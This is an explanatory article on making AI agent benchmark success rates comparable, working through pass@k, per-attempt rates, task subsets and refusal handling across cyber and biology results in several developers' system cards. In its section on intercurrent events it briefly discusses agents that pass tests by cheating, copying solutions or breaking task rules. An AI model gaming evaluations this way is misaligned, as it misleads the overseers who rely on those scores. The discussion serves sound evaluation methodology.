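# Making success rates on AI agent benchmarks comparable across laboratories and reports

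## What a success rate on an agent benchmark is made of

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks for testing agents. Developers and researchers usually summarize the results as a success rate, a percentage meant to show how much of the benchmark the agent can do. They publish these rates in product announcements, research papers and system cards, which are the reports on capabilities, risks and safeguards that developers release with a new model. Depending on the report, "success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, the share it solved every time, or an average over only part of the benchmark.

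*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) grew out of a practical question about which of two published results to cite. A paper and a blog post gave results about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects on GitHub. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with the two reports and the benchmark's code and still could not choose. The two results came from running the model inside different software, and one of those programs had since changed version.

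### The parts of a test

A language model on its own only produces text. To work as an agent, it needs a program that gives it instructions, offers it tools such as a command line or a web browser, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop. This program is called the scaffold, or harness. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model inside a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise says that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and model together. A success rate therefore describes the pair, and the same model may well have a different success rate in another scaffold.

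A task is one item of the benchmark, with its own starting state and test of success. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting state is a software project with an open issue. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs at a command line, a task might be to build the Linux kernel from source code.

The grader decides whether the agent succeeded. For programming tasks it is usually code that runs the project's tests, though some benchmarks use a second language model or a human judge. It should check the state of the world after the agent has finished, which can differ from the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

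An attempt is one independent try by an agent at one task, but the term varies between sources. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls it a "sample". In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a "sample" is a task and an "epoch" is an attempt (UK AISI, *Best Practices for Evaluations*). A success rate "over 500 samples" may therefore refer to 500 tasks or to 100 tasks with five attempts each.

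### Why the same agent succeeds and fails at the same task

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a range of likely ones. Evaluators can set the model's temperature to 0, which should make it always choose the most likely token. Two attempts can still differ, because rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. The timing of tools and programs in the test environment can also vary.

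*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how such a small difference can change whether an agent solves a task. The model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, twice attempted a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same in both attempts. At the 94th, one attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first attempt, the model then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. An early difference tends to grow because each step an agent takes depends on all the text before it.

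The same researchers ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores across its ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Stronger models also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five attempts per task by each of five recent agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5 had both passes and failures on 27% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 42%. Scores on a single task can vary just as widely when graders give partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

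We can think of each task as having its own success probability. Milletarì and Kundu treat this probability as fixed but unknown for a given agent and grader. The outcome can vary between attempts, but the probability stays the same. Another agent has its own probability of success on the same task.

### The grid of tasks and attempts

The raw result of an agent test is a grid. Each row is a task, each column is an attempt, and each cell holds a success (1) or a failure (0). An invented example with four tasks and five attempts can show most of what can go wrong later.

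| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |

Nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the per-attempt success rate is 45%. The agent solved three of the four tasks at least once (75%) and only one, task A, every time (25%). If the evaluator leaves out task D, the hardest, the per-attempt rate rises to 9 of 15, or 60%. All four percentages are correct, and a careless writer could call any of them "the success rate".

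The scores in row B are real. Sediqin and colleagues ran an agent built on the model GPT-5.6 Sol five times on the same task in annotating genetic variants, and it scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

How much the choice of reading matters varies considerably across published grids. Sediqin and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. It passed 24 at least once and 12 every time. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, where the agent operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. On *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the mid-range model GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results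 on the other 16.

| Agent and test | Per attempt | At least once in five | Every time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 4 tasks | 45% | 75% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87 tasks | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (low), 50 tasks | 87.2% | 88% | 84% |
| GLM-5.1, 32 test cases | between 57% and 87% | 96.9% | 46.9% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the three readings are within four percentage points of one another because nearly every row of its grid is all ones or all zeros. For GLM-5.1, the highest and lowest readings are fifty points apart. The counts of mixed rows do not determine its per-attempt rate, which could be anywhere from 57%, if each mixed case passed once, to 87%, if each passed four times. Converting one kind of figure into another requires the grid, or at least the number of successes in each row.

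### Six choices that turn a grid into one number

Getting from the grid to the published percentage requires six choices: which tasks to include, which attempts to include, what counts as success, how to combine the attempts at a task, how to average over tasks, and what budget to allow each attempt.

Dropping task D raised the invented agent's success rate from 45% to 60%. Evaluators often have a good reason to run only part of a benchmark, usually cost. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that running benchmarks of that kind in full costs thousands of dollars per model. They criticize papers that use a subset without saying so. There can also be a good reason to drop a task that the agent always fails. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. But readers who don't know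 that task D was dropped will assume that 60% is the result for the whole benchmark.

A success rate can also leave out attempts. An evaluator who runs each task once gets only one column of the grid, which in the example gives 50%, 50%, 25%, 75% or 25%, depending on the column. Evaluators may also discard attempts that crashed. If three of the failures on task C came from a server that went down, and the evaluator discards them, task C has one success in two attempts and the average over the four tasks becomes 52.5%. Sediqin and colleagues exclude attempts that failed for such reasons, while Aggarwal and colleagues run them again.

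Many graders award partial credit, so evaluators have to decide whether partial solutions count toward the success rate. The same GPT-6 Astra runs score 87.2% when only complete solutions count and 90.8% when the evaluator averages the partial scores. That 3.6-point gap is larger than the gap between the success rate per attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

The 45%, 75% and 25% figures come from different ways of combining the attempts. Reports often use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all k do. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the person who sets up an evaluation in Inspect can choose, with one line of configuration, whether the headline figure is the plain mean or the pass rate within five attempts.

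An average over tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose task A is the only one in its category and the other three tasks share a second category. Averaging the two category rates, 100% and 27%, gives 63%, although no cell of the grid has changed. AgentBench, for example, uses unequal weights. It weights each of its eight environments by the reciprocal of the average score across all tested models, so points in a hard environment count for more.

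The grid does not show the budget each agent was given. An agent that runs out of steps, time, money or tokens gets a zero, though the same attempt might have earned a one with a larger budget. Aggarwal and colleagues allowed GPT-6 Astra 500 steps per task, which a reader could not tell from the 87.2% alone. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two methods with equal scores can differ a thousandfold in the tokens they use.

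The choices also compound. The agent in the example scores 100% if a laboratory leaves out task D and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, but only 25% if the laboratory keeps all four tasks and requires every attempt to succeed.

### Who relies on these figures

Buyers are the most obvious readers of success rates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. A company that wants an agent to handle customer requests gets one attempt per request. If it buys the agent in the example because of the 75% success rate, the agent will succeed on 45% of similar requests. When customers return with the same problem, the agent will succeed every time only on task A.

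A buyer that runs its own trial can also be misled by chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times for each of six pairings of scaffold and model, and measured the quality of the delivered program on a continuous scale. A team comparing two of these pairings on three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher between 28% and 44% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues note that a reported improvement of 3% might persuade an organisation to adopt a new model, even though a gain of that size can come from luck in a single run.

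A regulator comparing reports from several companies can be misled if the companies use different measures. Suppose two developers test equally capable agents on the same hacking tasks and get the same grid of results. One reports the share of tasks solved at least once, 75%, and the other reports the per-attempt success rate, 45%. The regulator would focus its scrutiny on the first company, in effect penalizing it for choosing the more cautious measure. Similarly, if a developer switches from the first measure to the second between two models, a dangerous capability seems to shrink when it may have grown.

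Developers use success rates to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. If a company sets the threshold at 50% on a set of dangerous tasks, the agent in the example is below it at 45% per attempt but above it at 75% of tasks solved at least once. The decision then depends on a definition of success rate that the company may never have specified. The right definition depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success, so the 75% figure is a much better guide. If a single failed attempt would expose the attacker, the per-attempt rate better reflects the danger.

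## How recent safety reports count success

The cybersecurity chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) defines success in at least four ways. OpenAI used the results to rate GPT-5.5 "High" in cybersecurity, the same as GPT-5.4, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The higher "Critical" rating roughly means that a model could attack well-defended real systems without human help.

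OpenAI's cyber range has 15 scenarios in which the agent has to plan and carry out a long operation on simulated computer networks. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if at least one trial succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15, a "combined pass rate" of 93.33%. OpenAI also made 16 attempts at each puzzle in its capture-the-flag test, where the agent has to find a hidden string of text. It reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, "over the best set of rollouts", an ambiguous phrase. On CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications, it ran 34 of the 40 tasks three times each and reported pass@1, the per-attempt success rate.

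Three outside organizations also tested the model. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes the company's CyScenarioBench as a benchmark of multi-stage operations and its atomic tasks as covering separate skills. For both, OpenAI relays the number of tasks GPT-5.5 solved and its average success rate. UK AISI supplied pass@1 and pass@5 for its expert-level tasks, and a count of successful attempts at a long simulated attack on a corporate network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on two sets of tasks, but OpenAI gives no success rates from that work.

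CyScenarioBench appears again in two later publications, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September. The Anthropic figures below are from the card, as reported by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*.

| Tester and test | Tasks | Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber range | 15 | Passed if at least 1 of 16 trials succeeds | GPT-5.5: 14 of 15 (93.33%) |
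| OpenAI, capture-the-flag | Professional-level puzzles | pass@12 from 16 attempts | GPT-5.5 saturated the test |
| OpenAI, CVE-Bench | 34 of 40 | pass@1 over 3 attempts | GPT-5.5 slightly above earlier models |
| UK AISI, expert-level tasks | 21 (inferred) | pass@5 and pass@1 | GPT-5.5: 90.5% and 66.7% |
| UK AISI, corporate network | 1 | Successful attempts out of 10 | GPT-5.5: 1 of 10 |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench, April | 11 | Scenarios solved, and average success | GPT-5.5: 7 of 11 and 26% |
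| Anthropic, CyScenarioBench, July | 9 | Average success | Opus 5: 33.7%; Mythos 5: 47.0% |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench, September | 10 | Scenarios solved at least once, and average success | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 and 59% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, September | 226 | Challenges solved | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 |

GPT-5.5 looks like a big advance over GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's range, where GPT-5.4 passed 73.33% of scenarios, but a small one on CVE-Bench. The counting rules explain only part of this difference, because the tests also have different content. To explain why it did not rate GPT-5.5 Critical, OpenAI contrasted the 93.33% with the model's limited ability to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's main test of that ability, on widely used real software, has no success rate. OpenAI checked whether the model had produced a complete working exploit, and it had not.

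### What it takes to pass in 16 trials

An agent passes a scenario on OpenAI's range if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance that all 16 fail is (1 − p)^16, so the chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − p)^16. An agent therefore has an even chance of passing when p = 1 − 0.5^(1/16), or about 0.042, which is roughly one success in 24 attempts.

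If at least one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, an agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt passes 15% of the time. With a 10% chance it passes 81% of the time, and with a 20% chance, 97%. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of five will therefore usually get the same result as one that never fails. The number of attempts also matters a lot. UK AISI's pass@5 requires at least one success in five attempts, so an agent needs a 13% chance of success on each attempt to have an even chance of passing, about three times what it needs with 16 attempts. OpenAI's 93.33% and UK AISI's 90.5% are similar, but UK AISI gave the agent far fewer attempts at each task.

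Readers cannot work out GPT-5.5's per-attempt success rate from the 93.33%, because OpenAI lists only PASS or FAIL for each scenario. The model had 240 trials on the range, 16 in each of 15 scenarios. Its per-attempt rate could be as low as 5.8%, if it succeeded exactly once in each of the 14 scenarios it passed (14 out of 240), or as high as 93.3%, if it succeeded every time in those scenarios.

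The results for earlier models are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios (80%) and its successor GPT-5.4 passed 11 (73.33%), so the newer model appears to be worse. The entire difference comes from one scenario, Firewall Evasion, which GPT-5.3-Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed and GPT-5.5 passed.

GPT-5.4 may really have been worse at that scenario, but if all three models had had an even chance of passing it, the sequence pass, fail, pass would still have come up one time in eight. GPT-5.4's 16 failures make a high success probability unlikely, since an agent with a 17% chance per trial would fail all 16 only about 5% of the time. But the number of successes for GPT-5.3-Codex is missing. If it succeeded in 12 of its 16 trials, GPT-5.4 was clearly worse, but if it succeeded in only one, the two models may have been equally good.

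The rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more convincing, because three scenarios went from fail to pass and none went from pass to fail. OpenAI attributes the higher pass rate to GPT-5.5's "persistence at exploitation". That could well be right, but the gain would be the same 20 points whether GPT-5.5 solved those three scenarios once each or every time.

### More scenarios solved, or the same ones solved more often

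On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 scenarios and GPT-5.5 solved 7. The average success rate over the same 11 scenarios nearly tripled, from 9% to 26%. Someone who saw only the counts would probably call the improvement modest.

If every scenario has equal weight, dividing the average success rate by the share of scenarios solved at least once gives the agent's average success rate on those scenarios, because the scenarios it never solves add nothing to the average.

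| Model | Solved at least once | Average success, all scenarios | Average success, solved scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 9% | about 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 26% | about 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 (90%) | 59% | about 66% |

GPT-5.5 solved somewhat more scenarios than GPT-5.4, but the larger change was that it succeeded twice as often on those it could solve. Irregular found that the average cost per success on CyScenarioBench fell by a factor of 2.7, which we could not have predicted from the number of scenarios solved. The drop is close to what we would expect if an attempt cost about the same as before and succeeded 2.9 times as often.

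GPT-6 Astra was tested on one fewer scenario, so its row is not strictly comparable with the other two. Irregular provides a better comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which averaged 27% against GPT-6 Astra's 59%. Since 9 of the 10 scenarios have already been solved, the next model can raise that count by only one. GPT-6 Astra still fails about 40% of its attempts, so the average success rate will remain informative for longer than the count.

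Neither OpenAI nor Irregular states how many attempts each scenario got. More attempts would make the average success rate more precise without pushing it up or down, but they would tend to raise the count of solved scenarios. A scenario with a 5% chance of success per attempt will probably go unsolved in five attempts but will almost certainly be solved at least once in a hundred. The same problem affects the results on FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of attacks on current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is clearly a large gain, but without the number of attempts or an average over them, we cannot tell how reliably either model solves the challenges counted as solved.

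The two measures can even rank models in opposite orders. On Irregular's atomic tasks, GPT-5.5 solved every challenge at least once, with average success rates of 98% in network attack simulation, 92% in vulnerability research and exploitation, and 54% in evasion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, 100% and 52%, but solved only 20 of 22 challenges at least once. Both unsolved challenges must be in evasion, because it averaged 100% in the other two areas. GPT-6 Astra looks weaker than GPT-5.5, a model from five months earlier, by the number of challenges solved, but its average success is higher in two areas and about level in the third. Irregular may have changed the suite in between, in which case neither comparison is sound. GPT-5.6 Sol's averages of 94%, 85% and 51% are all slightly below GPT-5.5's, which could reflect a harder suite or ordinary variation between models.

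### The expert tasks of UK AISI

UK AISI's results for the same two models are quite different. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass@5 of 90.5% (±12.9 points) and GPT-5.4 had 71.4% (±19.8 points). Their pass@1 rates were 66.7% and 52.4%, respectively.

OpenAI does not give the number of expert-level tasks, but the percentages and margins fit a set of 21. If there were 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 19 at least once in five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The usual 95% margins for those results are 12.9 and 19.8 points. The pass@1 figures would then correspond to 70 successes in 105 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 55 in 105 for GPT-5.4.

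Dividing again by the share of tasks solved gives a success rate of 74% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for GPT-5.4 on the tasks each could solve. Almost all of GPT-5.5's improvement here came from solving four more tasks, whereas on CyScenarioBench most of it came from succeeding more often on the tasks it could solve. UK AISI's shorter tasks and Irregular's long scenarios therefore lead to different conclusions about whether GPT-5.5 is more reliable than GPT-5.4. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference may be partly luck, but readers could not see it if either tester had reported only one figure.

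The choice of rule also affected which model came first. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model UK AISI had tested, but only the second-highest pass@1. UK AISI later published its own results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert-level tasks in those results, ahead of Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%. If there were again 105 attempts, GPT-5.5's average had risen by the equivalent of five successes, from 70 to 75, which was enough to put it ahead of Claude Mythos Preview.

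GPT-5.4's pass@5 in OpenAI's system card happens to be 71.4% too. Someone who took one figure from each publication and described both as success rates on UK AISI's expert-level tasks would conclude that GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.4. Press coverage makes this mistake easy because it usually gives one percentage per model. The Decoder, for example, charted ten models' average success rates on the advanced tasks. Those are per-attempt rates and would not belong on the same axis as a pass@5.

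For its simulated attack on a corporate network, UK AISI counts the attempts in which the agent completes all 32 steps. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.5 did so in 1 of 10 attempts (2 of 10 in the later publication), and the best result for any model at the time of the card was 3 of 10. OpenAI's rule for its own range would count each of these results as a pass. Reporting "1 of 10" takes up no more space than "PASS" and shows that the agent can complete the attack but usually does not.

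### How Anthropic and Google present their results

onyxdigital reports that Anthropic averaged the solve rate over a nine-challenge subset of CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5 came first with 47.0%, followed by Opus 5 with 33.7%, Opus 4.8 with 24.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 with only 3.3%. "Solve rate" could mean the share of challenges solved at least once, but the numbers exclude that. One challenge out of nine is 11.1%, so a score of 3.3% is only possible if Anthropic averaged over repeated attempts or gave partial credit.

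If the scores are averages over attempts, they also set a minimum number of challenges solved. Sonnet 5 must have solved at least one of the nine, and Mythos 5 at least five, because solving four on every attempt would give only 44.4%. The true counts may be much higher. GPT-5.5 averaged 26% over 11 scenarios, which required solving at least three, and it solved seven.

This benchmark has so far appeared with 9, 10 and 11 scenarios, which makes it harder to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. Some comparisons are possible if Anthropic's nine scenarios are among Irregular's eleven. GPT-5.5's average on those nine would then be between about 10%, if it always solved the two scenarios missing from Anthropic's set, and about 32%, if it never solved them. Opus 4.8's 24.4% lies within that range, so we cannot tell which of the two models did better. Opus 5's 33.7% lies just above it. The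 same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, starting from ten scenarios, gives between 54% and 66%, well above Mythos 5's 47.0%. These comparisons also assume that the testers used similar scaffolds and budgets, and differences in those could easily matter more than the missing scenarios.

Summaries often leave out the numbers. In the executive summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations it reports, and names four of them. Readers need to know how each of the four tests counts success to interpret this comparison. If both models solve nearly every task at least once, a large gain in reliability would show up only in the per-attempt rate. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents both as upgrades, so the counting rules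 will also matter for comparing one version with the next.

The cybersecurity chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) organizes its results around whether the model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which Google considers that a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Separate parts of the chapter cover outside testing and elicitation, meaning efforts to get the best performance out of the model. It would be a mistake to rank Gemini 4 Argon against GPT-6 Astra by comparing this threshold verdict with Irregular's 59%, which is a success rate. But to the extent that the verdict rests on agent tests, it depends on the same choices as a success rate does. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt on a decisive task would probably pass under OpenAI's 16-trial rule and probably fail with only one attempt.

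### Which rule suits which purpose

The share of scenarios solved at least once is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but only if the number of attempts is realistic. Sixteen attempts is few for someone running agents in parallel on cheap computing power, and many for someone with a short period of access. The per-attempt rate is still useful because it determines how many attempts an attacker has to pay for. At a 4% chance per attempt, one success takes 25 attempts on average, while at 40% it takes two or three.

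OpenAI says it uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench partly because defenders can look for large numbers of attempts. An agent that succeeds on its first try is more likely to escape notice than one that needs sixteen, and reporting only the share of tasks solved at least once would not show this difference.

A security team that uses an agent to test its own systems should look at the per-attempt rate, like any other user. If the team can easily check whether a run worked, it can also run the agent several times and keep a successful result, which makes the at-least-once rate for that number of runs relevant too. OpenAI's range provides such a check because the scenario establishes whether the agent reached its goal, but on a real network, a run that finds nothing may mean that the agent failed or that there was nothing to find.

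A developer that wants early warning has good reason to count a single success. GPT-5.4 completed 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, though its average of 9% might suggest that it still couldn't carry out most long operations. The next model averaged 26%.

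## Defining success and deciding which attempts count

Every counting rule in these safety reports starts from a grid of successes and failures, so someone must first judge each attempt. This is easy when an agent either finds the hidden string or gives up. It is harder when the agent refuses the task, runs out of time, loses its server or steals the answer. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who stop taking a drug, switch to another one or die during a trial. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, addresses this problem in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), under which researchers define an "estimand" before the trial begins.

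### The parts of an estimand

An estimand is an exact description of the quantity a study is meant to estimate. The estimator is the method of calculation, and the estimate is the resulting number. Reports on AI agents always include the estimate, but readers often have to guess the estimand.

| Part | In a drug trial | In an agent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug and dose, and what the comparison group gets | The model version, scaffold, tools and budget, and any other agent in the comparison |
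| Population | The patients the question is about | The tasks the question is about |
| Variable | What researchers measure in each patient | What the grader checks in each attempt |
| Intercurrent events | What happens to the data of patients who stop or switch treatment | What happens to refusals, timeouts, crashes and cheating |
| Summary | For example, the difference in average blood pressure | For example, the per-attempt success rate |

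ICH defines intercurrent events as events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A patient who takes a second painkiller still has a pain score, but the score no longer reflects the first drug alone. Similarly, an agent that copies a solution from the internet may pass the test without having the skill it is meant to measure.

The estimand in a clinical trial compares what would happen to the same patients under different treatments, although each patient usually gets only one. An evaluator has the advantage of being able to give both agents the same tasks, as many times as the budget allows.

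A complete estimand for an agent evaluation might read:

> The reported figure is the per-attempt success rate of model M, in the version released on 3 September, on all 40 tasks of benchmark B. The model runs in scaffold S with a command line, no internet access and at most two million tokens per attempt. An attempt succeeds if the agent retrieves the hidden string through the vulnerability named in the task. Refusals, attempts that reach the token limit and strings obtained by breaking the task's rules count as failures. If a fault outside the agent's control stops an attempt, the evaluator runs it again. All tasks have equal weight.

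This approach would suit a security team that wants to know how much work the released model will do for it. A developer worried about misuse would keep most of the approach but treat refusals differently, because an attacker may find a way around them.

### Four ways to handle an interrupted attempt

An evaluator can count an interrupted attempt as a failure, count it as a success, leave it out or run it again.

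Counting an affected attempt as a failure corresponds to what ICH calls a composite variable strategy, which makes the event part of the outcome. For example, a patient who stops treatment because of side effects counts as not successfully treated. Leaving affected attempts out resembles a per-protocol analysis, which covers only the patients who followed the trial plan. ICH warns that such an analysis can be severely biased, because the patients who stay on plan may differ between groups. Rerunning an attempt under conditions that prevent the event is a hypothetical strategy, which estimates what would have happened without the event.

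In medicine, the intention-to-treat rule keeps every patient in the analysis whether or not they stuck to the treatment. Applied literally to agents, the rule would keep every attempt that started and grade its final state. This would protect against selective exclusion, but it would also give full credit to attempts that succeeded by cheating.

Suppose a share s of all attempts succeed normally and a share e end in an event such as a refusal. The success rate is s if the evaluator counts the event as a failure, s + e if they count it as a success, and s/(1 − e) if they exclude those attempts. With 50% normal successes and 10% refusals, the three rates are 50%, 60% and 55.6%. The rate after exclusion always lies within the range set by the other two.

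Rerunning crashed attempts until they finish normally gives, on average, the same success rate on a given task as excluding them. Sediqin and colleagues exclude crashed attempts and Aggarwal and colleagues repeat them, but this difference alone should not make their results incomparable. The exception is a task on which every attempt crashes, because excluding the attempts then removes the task from the average.

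| Event | Counted as failure | Counted as success | Left out | Run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Too low for capability, right for users of the released model | Upper bound on capability | Right only if the agent would do equally well on the refused tasks | Useful with a version that does not refuse |
| Timeout | Right for the stated limit | Too high | Usually too high, because slow attempts are often on hard tasks | With a longer limit, measures something else |
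| Crash from an outside fault | Too low | Too high | Little bias if crashes are unrelated to difficulty | Little bias, under the same condition |
| Cheating | Right for work done within the rules, possibly too low for capability | Too high | Can go either way, and may remove the hardest tasks | Best for capability, once the loophole is closed |

Crashes also need to be separated by cause. ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, such as the outcome of a patient who was still being followed when the trial ended. A power cut at the data centre is closer to missing data, and repeating the attempt is a good remedy. But an agent can also crash its own environment by filling the disk or shutting down a program it needs, and repeating the attempt would then hide the agent's failure.

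Evaluators usually have to read the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, to find the cause. The problems UK AISI found in 6,390 transcripts included refusals and faulty tools, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Successful attempts need checking too, because an evaluator who looks for faults only in failed attempts, and reruns the faulty ones, gives the agent extra chances and raises the success rate.

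Some graders count a crashed attempt as a success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A program that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, and an agent that crashed before its first step would presumably have done as well. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the software detect interruptions in the connection to outside services and stop the evaluation, so that users know about the problem.

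Timeouts are simpler, since an agent that needs more time than the limit allows has failed under that limit. But if the agent has already fixed the program and is only running extra checks when time runs out, the evaluator can either fail the attempt automatically or grade the program as it stands. Grading it makes more sense if a user would have kept the repaired program.

### Refusals in the GPT-6 Astra tests

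Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean only that the model declined to answer. For four biology tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both a plain score and an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes. These tests consist of questions, but evaluators of agents also have to choose how to count refusals. The middle column below applies the formula for exclusion and assumes that refused questions earned nothing in the plain score.

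| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |

On the tacit knowledge test, which covers practical know-how that is hard to find in print, the percentages fit 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The model is below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it under either of the other two ways of counting them. On the other three tests, the way refusals are counted doesn't change whether the model is above or below the threshold.

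OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound. The score is sensible for deciding on safeguards, since the model might well have known the 16 answers. It is much less suitable for tracking progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in its scores to safety training rather than greater capability.

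SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested the model, and its results in the same card exclude refused questions. In SecureBio's testing, the model scored 57.8% on a test called VCT, which appears to be the same set of 322 virology questions for which OpenAI's adjusted score is 63.11%. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's figure too lowers it to 60.2%, which removes a little over half of the 5.3-point gap. The rest could come from chance or from SecureBio's use of a pre-release checkpoint.

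Excluding refusals can also distort comparisons between models. On another SecureBio test, WCB, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. If the two models refused different questions, these percentages measure performance on different sets of questions. ICH warns against the same mistake in clinical trials, where the patients who stop one treatment often differ from those who would stop the other. Researchers can't observe how a patient would have reacted to both treatments, but an evaluator can check which questions each model refused and compare the two on the questions that neither refused.

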